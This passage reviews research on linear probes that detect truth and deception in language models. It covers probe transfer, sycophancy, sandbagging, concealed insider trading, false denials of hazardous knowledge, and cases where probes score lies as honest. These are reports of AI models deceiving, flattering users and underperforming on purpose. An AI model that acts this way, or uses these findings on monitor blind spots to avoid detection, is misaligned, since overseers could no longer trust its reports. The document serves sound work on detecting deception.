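Negation causes less trouble in some models than in others. Marks and Tegmark found the reversal between "larger than" and "smaller than" statements in LLaMA-2-13B but not in the 70-billion-parameter model. In LLaMA-2-7B, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". Marks and Tegmark interpreted these results to mean that small models represent the surface features of a text, while larger ones increasingly represent abstractions such as truth.

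In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about one subject and tested them on the negated versions, using eight Llama models. The probes transferred on none of the six subjects in Llama-2-7B, four in both Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers argue that failures like the one Levinstein and Herrmann found come mostly from the model rather than the probing method, since four kinds of probe gave similar results on the more capable models.

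They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. This is a low bar, so the counts show little more than whether $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$. A model that fails on every subject may still have a usable $t_G$ that a probe trained on both versions could find.

Parameter count is only part of the explanation. Llama-3.1-8B did as well as the larger but older Llama-2-13B, so better training probably matters too. In one exception that Marks and Tegmark could not explain, training on cities and negated cities together gave poor difference-of-means probes on the 70-billion-parameter model.

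### From statements to questions and answers

Truthfulness probes transfer less easily between the tasks chat models usually perform, such as answering questions and summarising documents, than between statements of fact. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a logistic regression probe for Llama-2-7B-chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The probe told right from wrong answers 82.3% of the time on new TruthfulQA questions, but only 54.4% of the time on eight other datasets. A difference-of-means probe fell from 77.1% to 50.7%. Asking the model whether an answer was correct worked better on the other datasets, at 63.3%.

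The researchers then trained on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task. They tested on the same eight datasets, which belong to three kinds of task absent from training: short answers from memory, summaries and sentence completion. Accuracy rose to 69.2% for logistic regression and 70.5% for difference of means. On Mistral-7B, difference of means reached 77.1%. Adding more tasks generally helped, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This makes sense if the original probe had learned a quirk of TruthfulQA, because more questions from the same source would share the quirk but other datasets would not.

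The training data left out whole kinds of task, so this result is much better evidence for a shared direction than a joint probe's success would be. However, the probes read from selected attention outputs across several layers, and probes on the residual stream were at least three points less accurate.

The recovery was also partial, since logistic regression reached 79.1% accuracy when training included examples from the test datasets, about ten points more than on unseen tasks. Some of this difference may have little to do with truth. On one set of news summaries, accuracy rose from 64% to 90% once the probe had trained on that set. GPT-4-turbo wrote many of the wrong answers in the collection, so the probe may have learned to recognise that model's style.

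Bao and colleagues trained probes only on single factual statements, affirmative and negated. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probes transferred to "and" and "or" sentences on all six subjects, though "or" was noticeably harder on three of them. They also transferred to TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They ranked MMLU answers better than probes trained on MMLU, possibly because the model knows most of the simple facts but not all of the exam answers, so the simple facts provide cleaner training labels.

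To test the probe's usefulness, the researchers had the model generate 20 answers to each trivia question and kept only those that the probe rated as probably true. Of all the answers, 55.3% were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of them, and 64.1% of the accepted answers were correct. This means the probe favoured correct answers, keeping about 93% of them, but still let through about 65% of the wrong ones.

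Probes trained on facts also transferred to tasks where the answer is in a passage supplied with the question, and to judging whether a summary matches its article. The passages in such datasets are mostly accurate, so an answer supported by the text is usually also true. Testing whether the same direction represents both "true in the world" and "supported by this text" would require passages that contain falsehoods.

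### Where the lie falls in a conversation

Most of these probes read a single token at the end of the text. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, examined how probes perform when the falsehood comes earlier. They placed the statements used by Bürger and colleagues in short, prewritten conversations in which an assistant says something true or false. They tested the probes on two 8-billion-parameter models, always on a subject left out of the probes' training.

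Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to short conversations that ended on the lie, but very poorly when unrelated small talk followed the lie. Training on a short conversation instead did not solve the problem, and neither did the classifier based on $t_G$.

Transfer improved greatly when every conversation ended with the same phrase asking the model to look for truths and lies in it. A control phrase asking the model to count letters also helped, but less. So part of the benefit came from having every text end in the same way, and part from directing the model back to the question of truth. The truth-and-lies phrase slightly reduced transfer among the short conversations.

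By the last token of a long conversation, the model may no longer carry information about a sentence several lines back, so the result doesn't show that the model represents truth differently in long conversations. Marks and Tegmark found that information about a statement's truth gathers at its final word and full stop, and a probe that read those tokens might have caught the lie without any closing phrase. The MMLU experiments of Bao and colleagues are consistent with this. When they placed five worked examples before a question, giving three of them wrong answers barely changed the probes' results, because the probes classified the last answer. That is the right behavior for a monitor that checks each sentence as the model writes it, but it is useless for finding an earlier lie from the end of a transcript.

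Longer texts also make thresholds harder to set. Bürger and colleagues found that scores along $t_G$ shrink as a sentence gets longer, so they multiplied the scores by the square root of the number of tokens. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens avoided the issue by subtracting the average activation for each subject and format. A monitor that processes one conversation at a time has no such average, so it would need another way to set its threshold.

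### Beyond simple English facts

The evidence for a shared truth direction is strongest for changes of subject. The direction can also transfer across negation if the training data include negated statements, which may be unnecessary for the most capable models. The evidence is less clear for changes of format, partly because most studies choose one layer and one token in advance. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that truth directions appear in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later ones for reasoning tasks. A probe fixed at the best layer for simple facts could therefore miss a direction in a later layer. They also found that instructing the model to judge correctness changes the directions and how well they transfer.

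Nearly all the statements in this work are also uncontroversial, which leaves open whether the probes detect truth or what people commonly believe. Marks and Tegmark say that their data can't separate the two. The difference would matter most for a model that encodes facts unknown to the people who label its training data. Azaria and Mitchell expected that a probe trained in one language would work in another, but they tested only English.

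A model can also speak for someone whose beliefs are false. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight existing probes on them. Many of the probes did badly, particularly at telling a character's correct answers from its incorrect ones. In that setting, what the speaker believes can differ from what is true, as it also can in fiction and flattery.

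## Truth directions that range from general to specific

Ying and colleagues tested truth probes on fiction and flattery as well as on more ordinary kinds of truth. Some probes transferred almost perfectly to other domains and others did little better than chance, which fits neither a single truth direction nor a separate one for every domain. The researchers proposed a "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis", in which some directions in a model track truth in every domain, some in a few and some in only one. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, and the mixture determines which other domains the probe works in.

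### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

The main dataset covers definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. For the first four, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write true claims and then make them false by adding a "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. This produced about 1,200 statements for each type. The ethical set has 4,000 examples, each pairing a short description of an action with an assistant's verdict on whether it is wrong. Two other datasets contain unusual kinds of lies.

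| Set | Counts as honest | Counts as a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is "not wrong" | Telling a jury the correct information is "wrong" |
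| Sycophantic | The user favours the model's own answer, A, and the model answers A | The user favours D, and the model switches from A to D |
| Expectation-inverted | A model playing a dishonest person says something false | A model playing a dishonest person says something true |

To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers first had Llama-3.3-70B answer science and medicine questions from the MMLU exam. They then repeated the questions with an introduction from a user who listed impressive credentials, such as a physics professorship at Stanford, and named an answer. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time, and less often when its original answer was correct or when it was confident in that original answer. Each lie has an honest counterpart with the same question and the same user, who now favours the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases,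 so a probe can't tell lies from honest answers by detecting agreement.

The expectation-inverted set uses about 600 statements from Azaria and Mitchell's data, each preceded by the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because the user has asked for false statements, Ying and colleagues label false statements as honest and true ones as lies. They also tested their probes on three benchmarks of goal-directed deception, such as covering up insider trading.

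### Which probes transferred

The main results are for Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained logistic regression probes on residual stream activations at layer 33, averaged over the tokens of the assistant's reply.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one set | New examples from the same set | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lies | About 0.55 |
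| Sycophantic lies | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lies | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All sets together | Each set | About as good as the best single-set probe |

Probes trained on only one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, which is the paper's best evidence for a shared representation. Transfer to and from ethical truth is especially informative because the assistant's reply in that set is always one of two stock sentences, and whether it is right depends on the action the user described. A probe that detected only the word "not" would perform at chance on this set, as long as the two replies were right equally often.

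The scores may still somewhat overstate transfer, because the researchers chose the layer, probe type and other settings to maximise average transfer among these same kinds of truth. The definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements also all come from one model, follow the same request ("Please tell me a fact") and were made false in the same few ways. A wording-only baseline like Garg's would show how much of the transfer among these four sets a text classifier could match.

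Poulis and colleagues point out that difficulty also varies little among the five kinds. When they varied it, they found that truth probes for a harder factual task, checking a stated count of how many of five listed cities are in Germany, became accurate only in later layers, as probes for arithmetic did. The sycophancy set consists of exam questions, which are much harder than facts about triangles, and this may explain part of the failure to transfer. The choice of layer may matter too, since in most of the models that Ying and colleagues examined, transfer between sycophancy and the other kinds of truth peaked twice, in the middle layers and in late ones.

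### When the user expects a falsehood

The AUROC of 0.28 is below chance because of how the researchers labelled the data. If they had counted the true statements in the expectation-inverted set as honest, the same probe would have scored 0.72. The probe therefore captures part of the ordinary truth direction, with the sign reversed. The labelling is also debatable, since von Klinski and colleagues count a model's false statements as the lies when it plays a character with false beliefs.

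Instructions to deceive can change what a truth probe measures. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) had two models judge factual statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. According to Ying and colleagues' summary of the results, probe outputs matched the answer the model had been told to give, not the true one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) compares this with the problem of negation. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences mixes truth with a direction that flips under negation. Similarly, a probe trained only on cooperative conversations may mix truth with the answer the model is told to give.

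As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model represents truth along the direction $t = (2, 0)$ and "this is what I am supposed to say" along $r = (0, 1)$. In an ordinary conversation, an honest statement is both true and expected, so the difference between honest and dishonest statements is $t + r = (2, 1)$. In the expectation-inverted set, the "honest" statement is false but expected, so the difference is $-t + r = (-2, 1)$.

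| Probe | Gap on ordinary statements | Gap on expectation-inverted statements |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary statements: $(2, 1)$ | 5 | −3 |
| Trained on inverted statements: $(-2, 1)$ | −3 | 5 |
| Truth alone: $(1, 0)$ | 2 | −2 |
| Expected answer alone: $(0, 1)$ | 1 | 1 |

Each single-set probe does worse than chance on the other set, even though the model represents truth the same way in both. *The Truth Was Never Gone* therefore warns that a below-chance score under deceptive instructions does not show that truth was lost, and it recommends training truth probes on both cooperative and deceptive contexts when labelled examples of deception are available. The invented example doesn't reproduce the asymmetry in the real results, where the probes for ordinary truth scored 0.55 on the inverted set, not 0.28. Logistic regression can produce this asymmetry because it also adjusts for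 how the activations vary within each set.

### What the joint probe detects

The example also casts doubt on what the joint probe measures. A probe for literal truth cannot classify both sets correctly, because their labels disagree about whether a true statement is honest. A probe that tracks whether the model gives the expected answer can, but it would not help with sycophancy, where the model gives the user the desired answer in both the lie and its honest counterpart. To work on every set, the joint probe probably has to combine several signals, and calling the result a direction for truth is misleading.

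Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe only on new examples from the datasets it was trained on, so their results don't establish that a domain-general direction exists either. They caution that even a broadly trained detector may miss new kinds of deception.

The missing experiment is to train on every set except sycophantic lying, test on sycophantic lying, and repeat this for each of the other sets. Liu and colleagues ran a similar test by leaving out whole types of task, and their truthfulness probes stayed well above chance. However, their tasks did not include flattery or a user who wants falsehoods.

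### Comparing probes by their scores

Ying and colleagues explain the pattern of transfer by the weighted similarity between probes, known as the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B)=\frac{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ is the probe from the training domain, $w_B$ is a probe trained on the test domain and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test domain's activations. For example, the hypothetical probes $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$ have an ordinary cosine of $-0.6$. If activations have a variance of 100 along the first entry and 1 along the second, the weighted cosine is $(100 - 4)/(100 + 4) = 0.92$. The two probes rank examples almost identically because the second entry barely affects the scores.

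The weighted cosine fits transfer closely ($R^2 = 0.98$, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine), which is less surprising given how it is defined. The numerator, $w_A^{\top}\Sigma\,w_B$, is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data, and the two square roots are the standard deviations of those scores, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between the scores. Probe B was trained on the test domain and separates true from false statements there almost perfectly, so its scores nearly match the labels. If A's scores correlate strongly with B's, they must also correlate strongly with the labels, and A will have a high AUROC.

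Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out the relationship exactly. Let $s$ be the gap between the average scores that probe A gives to the two classes, divided by the typical spread within a class. If the classes are of equal size, the scores in each are normally distributed and B separates the domain very well, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \cos_{\Sigma}\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^{2}}}$$

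where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression for the cosine is also the correlation between A's scores and the labels themselves. Both quantities level off as $s$ grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line:

| $s$ | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

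The same line should appear for any property that a probe can detect, and it also appeared for properties other than truth. $R^2$ was 0.98 for probes that classify an author's or subject's gender, and 0.94 for a mixture of standard language tasks, such as sorting news by topic. The ordinary cosine gave an $R^2$ of only 0.06 on that mixture. We therefore learn little about truth in particular from the fit. The fit also depends on the type of probe, since $R^2$ fell to 0.79 with difference-of-means probes.

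Computing the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on the target domain, so developers can't use it to predict transfer to a domain for which they have no labels. If they have labels, they can measure the AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is more useful for judging older evidence. Ordinary cosines were near zero for most pairs of sets, including pairs with excellent transfer. The near-right angles that other researchers have reported between probes for answer correctness are therefore weak evidence of separate representations.

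### Erasing directions one at a time

If general and specific directions coexist, it should be possible to remove one kind and find the other. Ying and colleagues first did this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a probe, removes its direction from every activation, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats. If $v$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, each removal replaces an activation $x$ with

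$$x' = x - (v^{\top}x)\,v$$

Their version, Stratified INLP, has two stages. In the first, the researchers trained each probe on all the sets together and extracted five directions at right angles to one another. Accuracy along the first direction ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of sets, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth. In the second stage, they ran INLP on each set separately and extracted four more directions from each. Most of these worked well on their own set but were near chance on the others.

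The first stage has the same weakness as the joint probe, because the researchers trained and tested on the same domains. The number of directions is also hard to interpret. In the earlier invented model, which represents truth along $(1, 0)$ and formality along $(1, 1)$, logistic regression finds a probe near $(1, -1)$. Removing this direction turns the truth direction into $(½, ½)$, so a second probe can still beat chance, and INLP would then count two truth directions even though the model has only one.

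The second stage shows that each set contains information that separates its true statements from its false ones but does not help with the other sets. This information may not be about truth, because once the shared directions are removed, a pattern of phrasing found in only one set would look the same as a domain-specific truth direction.

For directions of intermediate generality, the researchers used least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which removes everything a linear probe could use to tell two classes apart while changing the activations as little as possible. For true and false statements in one domain, with average activation $\mu$, covariance $\Sigma$ and difference of means $\delta$, it computes

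$$x' = x-\frac{w^{\top}(x-\mu)}{w^{\top}\delta}\,\delta,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

Ying and colleagues erased one of the five kinds of truth at a time by shifting each activation along $\delta$ until the average activations for true and false statements coincided. They then trained new probes on all the sets. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, while probes for the other kinds still worked almost perfectly on their own sets. The five kinds therefore can't rely only on a single shared direction, because erasing it for one would have erased it for all. But a probe can keep working even when two directions differ only slightly, so we can't tell from this result how much of each representation is specific to one kind of truth.

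The new probes still transferred to some domains and failed on others, and the pattern depended on both the erased kind and the kind used for training. The researchers conclude that different groups of domains share different directions. Some surviving transfer is to be expected even without such groups. Suppose that domains A, B and C share the first entry of the activations and that each has one further entry of its own:

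| Domain | Difference before erasing C | Difference after erasing C |
|---|---|---|
| A | $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ | $(½, 1, 0, -½)$ |
| B | $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | $(½, 0, 1, -½)$ |
| C | $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ | $(0, 0, 0, 0)$ |

The last column shows the effect of erasing C if activations vary equally in all directions within each class. A's probe now has a gap of ½ in B, down from 1, and a gap of 0 in C. The model has only one general direction and three specific ones, but this result makes A and B appear to share a direction that C lacks. However, erasing C in this simple model always shrinks the remaining gaps between other domains by the same proportion, which makes the uneven losses in the real data harder to explain this way. Those losses are better evidence that some domains overlap more than others.

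Ying and colleagues also estimated how widely the directions are shared. They assigned each possible group of domains a "capacity", meaning the amount of truth information shared by exactly those domains, and looked for a small set of capacities that reproduced the transfer scores before and after erasure. Groups of three to six domains had the largest capacities. But the method assumes that erasing one domain removes all of the capacity shared by every domain. In the example above, half of the transfer from the general direction survives erasure, and the method would have to attribute that half to a smaller group. The estimate therefore probably understates how much truth information all domains share.

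### Steering with general and specific directions

Steering is a useful check on the erasure results, because directions that only reflect habits of phrasing should have little effect on a model's answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with the specific directions helped slightly (+0.05 on average), while steering with the general one hurt (−0.07). The specific directions that helped did so mostly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but it raised the wrong one more.

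The effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. Steering had almost no effect when the model initially preferred the wrong answer, so the specific directions did not correct its mistakes. Effects this small would be easier to interpret if they were compared with the effects of random directions of the same length.

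Many of the specific directions came from datasets of plain facts, which gave them an advantage on a factual test. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one, so the general direction may have failed because sycophancy was mixed into it. Ying and colleagues suggest instead that general directions are only sums of specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones. If so, a general probe could still work as a monitor for lies, but only for the kinds whose directions are in the sum.

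### How post-training separates sycophancy from other falsehoods

The gap between sycophancy and other falsehoods is smaller in base models, which have not gone through post-training. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, compared with 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. The 0.62 is higher than the 0.55 reported earlier partly because the researchers penalised large weights more heavily here. The two Qwen models tested showed a similar change, but only with the heavier penalty. Even before post-training, the probes transferred only partly to sycophantic lies, and how well they transferred depended on their settings.

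Post-training seems to leave the direction for plain facts mostly intact. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) took truth probes from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied them unchanged to the chat version. On six sets of factual statements, the base model's probes scored within four percentage points of the chat model's own, and often slightly higher. They also worked about as well for steering. The separation that Ying and colleagues found is therefore more likely to come from a change in how the model represents sycophancy than in how it represents facts.

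Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. They did not reverse the separation to see whether sycophancy declined, so post-training could have caused both changes independently.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) studied models that abandon correct answers and found limited overlap between the sycophancy direction and truth directions from earlier work, which supports a partial separation between sycophancy and truth. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that their mechanisms are not distinct. Across twelve models, many of the same attention heads (the components that copy information between tokens) responded to both false statements and users' mistakes. Probes trained on users' mistakes also transferred well to false statements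 in three of the four models tested.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the labels differ. Pandey's probes distinguish users who are wrong from users who are right, before the model has replied, while Ying and colleagues' probes distinguish replies in which the model gave up its own answer from replies in which it kept it. A chat model could represent a user's mistake much as it represents any other falsehood, yet represent its own agreement with that mistake quite differently.

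## Deception: one intent or many

A truth probe is meant to detect false statements, while a deception probe is meant to detect the intent to mislead, so it should flag a misleading half-truth but not an honest mistake. For one deception probe to work in every setting, a model would have to represent that intent in a similar way when it hides a crime, fails a test on purpose, denies knowing a dangerous fact or flatters a user. Probes trained on staged lies detect some of these almost perfectly, but on others they score honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

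### Reading intent from an instruction

The most widely copied deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, which Bajwa and Poesio also used. Each fact appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. The probe reads the fact without its last five tokens, which leaves text such as "The blue whale is the". A logistic regression learns to tell which instruction preceded the fact.

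This pairing keeps the subject of the facts out of the probe. Suppose the activation on fact $j$ is a part $f_j$ that depends on the fact plus a part $g$ that depends on the instruction. The difference of means is then

$$\theta = \operatorname{mean}_j\,(f_j + g_{\text{dishonest}}) - \operatorname{mean}_j\,(f_j + g_{\text{honest}}) = g_{\text{dishonest}} - g_{\text{honest}}$$

Logistic regression doesn't cancel the facts exactly, but a feature that both members of every pair share doesn't help it tell them apart. It therefore relies on whatever the two instructions change inside the model. That could be an intention to deceive, but it could also be a persona, a manner of speaking or obedience to an odd request.

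The probe nevertheless transferred well to some realistic lies, with AUROCs above 0.96 on replies that conceal insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a capabilities test). But Natarajan and colleagues got an AUROC of only 0.518 on sandbagging when they used the same method on Gemma 2 9B.

Another headline result turned out to be too high. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught 96% of lies in role-play scenarios, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released code set this threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a reply by its average score. After they corrected the threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies. The correction does not change the AUROCs.

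The probe also raises false alarms on harmless fiction and role-play. Levy (2024) examined related classifiers in *Is This Lie Detector Really Just a Lie Detector?* and concluded that they mostly separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. This is a side effect of the training data, because "pretend you are a dishonest person" is itself a request for role-play. The honest instruction also asks the model to pretend, but an honest persona is much closer to the model's usual one.

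### Lies under pressure and denials of knowledge

Testing such probes properly requires lies that a model produces itself and evidence that it believes otherwise. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. They wrote 1,500 scenarios that give a model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance because it speaks for a company with something to hide. To establish the model's beliefs, they ask about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers are inconsistent, they treat the model as having no belief. MASK doesn't count it as a lie when a model is wrong about a fact and repeats the error under pressure.

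The benchmark covers only explicit falsehoods, not omissions. Each scenario includes an intent to mislead, but the researchers don't check for that intent. A language model assigns the labels, which matched human labels on 86.4% of a validation sample.

Natarajan and colleagues ran the standard probe on five parts of MASK, again using Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC was 0.842 when the model wrote disinformation but 0.374 when it lied about well-known facts. One example suggests why the second score is below chance. The model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, truthfully answers an airline executive who asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, and the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe does this when the role calls for a lie and the model tells the truth. As noted earlier, truth probes can similarly confuse what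 is true with what the model is supposed to say.

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, is larger and more varied. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, spread over seven datasets. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, compared the benchmark's own instruction-pair probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, with a probe they trained in the same way at layer 40:

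| Dataset | What the model does when it lies | AUROC, layer 20 | AUROC, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Tries to persuade the user of something false about itself | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | States a falsehood on request | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | Conceals that it used inside information | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Harm-pressure choice | Picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
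| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Gender secret | Denies knowing the user's gender, after fine-tuning to keep it secret | 0.45 | 0.52 |

The instructed and openly encouraged lies at the top are easy to detect at either layer. On the other datasets, the choice of layer can turn a good detector into one that scores lies as less deceptive than honest responses, and no single layer is best for every dataset.

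The 0.12 and the 0.94 may both come mostly from wording, even though they look like opposite results. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in the knowledge report are denials such as "I do not know the answer", while only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers are. Scoring replies only by whether they deny knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916, or 0.084 with the sign reversed. A probe that responds to denials could get an AUROC near either value, depending on whether it happens to score them high or low.

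To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues looked only at replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these, the layer-40 probe had an AUROC of 0.779. Only 2.5% of random directions exceeded 0.733, which is somewhat lower. So the probe detects a little more than the wording, although the false denials also answer different questions from the true ones. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies, the probe flagged none of the 139 lies.

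In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) saw the same reversal in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained five types of probe on lies from another dataset, and all five had AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19 on the knowledge report. They concluded that the model represents a fabrication and a false denial of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because a probe that scores denials low would produce the same AUROCs.

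The labels for the harm-pressure choice set are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had a model without the usual safety refusals check Llama's answers, and it disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. Middling scores on this set may reflect wrong labels as much as any failure of the probe.

### Whether each kind of lie needs its own probe

Natarajan and colleagues think the standard probe fails because deception is not one thing. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens, and measured how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained. They repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B:

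| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma 2 9B | Share of variance, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The researchers take this as evidence that the probes detect intent rather than content. It does show that the wording of the instructions matters a great deal. But the facts account for a small share largely because the design puts each fact on both sides of the comparison. A probe for a persona or for obedience would be just as insensitive to the facts.

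The small share for the layer depends on the test data. The measurement used samples from three datasets, including the convincing game and instructed deception, where Llama's scores also barely changed between layers. The layer would probably have mattered much more if the samples had come from insider trading and the knowledge report.

They then asked whether different lies call for different instructions. Using a taxonomy of human deception, they wrote a pair of instructions for each of 16 types, including white lies, evasion, concealment, forgery and lies under pressure. For concealment, the honest version tells the model to be open about the basis for its claims, and the dishonest version tells it to hide how it knows things or leave out relevant context. They also wrote 34 pairs that rephrased the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and 7 control pairs for behaviours such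 as joking. These are the mean AUROCs over ten datasets:

| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

Some of the gains from matching were large. A probe for lies under pressure raised the score on MASK's well-known facts from 0.374 to 0.697, and a probe for concealment raised the score on sandbagging from 0.518 to 0.657. The score on the convincing game had little room to improve and went from 0.984 to 0.985.

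The 0.797 is an upper bound rather than a prediction, because the researchers picked each winning probe using the same data they scored it on. The smallest dataset has only 27 lies and 27 honest answers. On that dataset, we would expect the best of 16 independent, pure-noise probes to score about 0.64. The real probes are correlated and most datasets are larger, so selection inflates the actual result by less. The best probe on one half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. The 0.721 may underestimate what a single probe can achieve, because the validation data came from only three of the ten datasets.

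Matching gets a fairer test when the type of lie is named in advance. Natarajan and colleagues generated a new dataset for each of the 16 types, and the matched probe ranked in the top three for 8 of them, compared with about 3 expected from random rankings. It also beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16. For evasion, hoaxes and forgery, the matched probes had AUROCs of about 0.99, but so did many probes for other types. The model was following instructions in all these datasets, so they don't show whether a matched probe would detect the same type of lie when nobody had asked for it.

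The probes' scores also overlapped. Six probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85. Another six, including those for concealment, overt lies and lies under pressure, averaged 0.53, and the probes for backstabbing, hoaxes and pretense averaged 0.59. The probe for invented sources did not group with any other, and the controls formed their own group. This suggests the 16 types reduce to a few directions. However, the correlations pool all ten datasets, so two probes' scores can correlate because, for example, both are higher for fiction than for trivia, even if the probes flag different answers as lies.

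Training one probe on many kinds of lies has not reliably improved detection. Cooney and colleagues trained a general probe with the varied instructions from Natarajan and colleagues and tested it on a broad set of prompted lies. Across more than 30 models, its median balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly, was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for a probe trained with the standard instructions. Neither probe was matched to the kind of lie being tested, so this result doesn't contradict the case for matching.

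Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions or exaggerations, or on a mixture of all three, and tested them on four Liars' Bench datasets. The best training data depended on the dataset and layer, but it was never the mixture. Omissions worked best for the knowledge-report dataset at both layers, which makes sense because denying knowledge is a way of withholding it. The experiment used only 1,000 training examples and one model, so small differences in the ranking may not be meaningful.

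### The part that transfers

A probe that fails in a new domain may still contain a part that would have worked there. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, looked for such a part in a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the probe on role-play scenarios and tested it on two versions of the insider-trading scenario and on sandbagging. It did fairly well on one insider-trading test (0.874) but worse on the other (0.706) and on sandbagging (0.606).

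They then described the activations using principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the role-play activations vary along them. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added whichever of the first 100 most improved the AUROC on the target dataset. They took the probe's weights only from role-play but used labelled target examples to choose its components. The search kept 8 to 15 components on average. On held-out target examples, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 for insider trading and from 0.606 to 0.832 for sandbagging. A probe trained directly on sandbagging reached 0.869.

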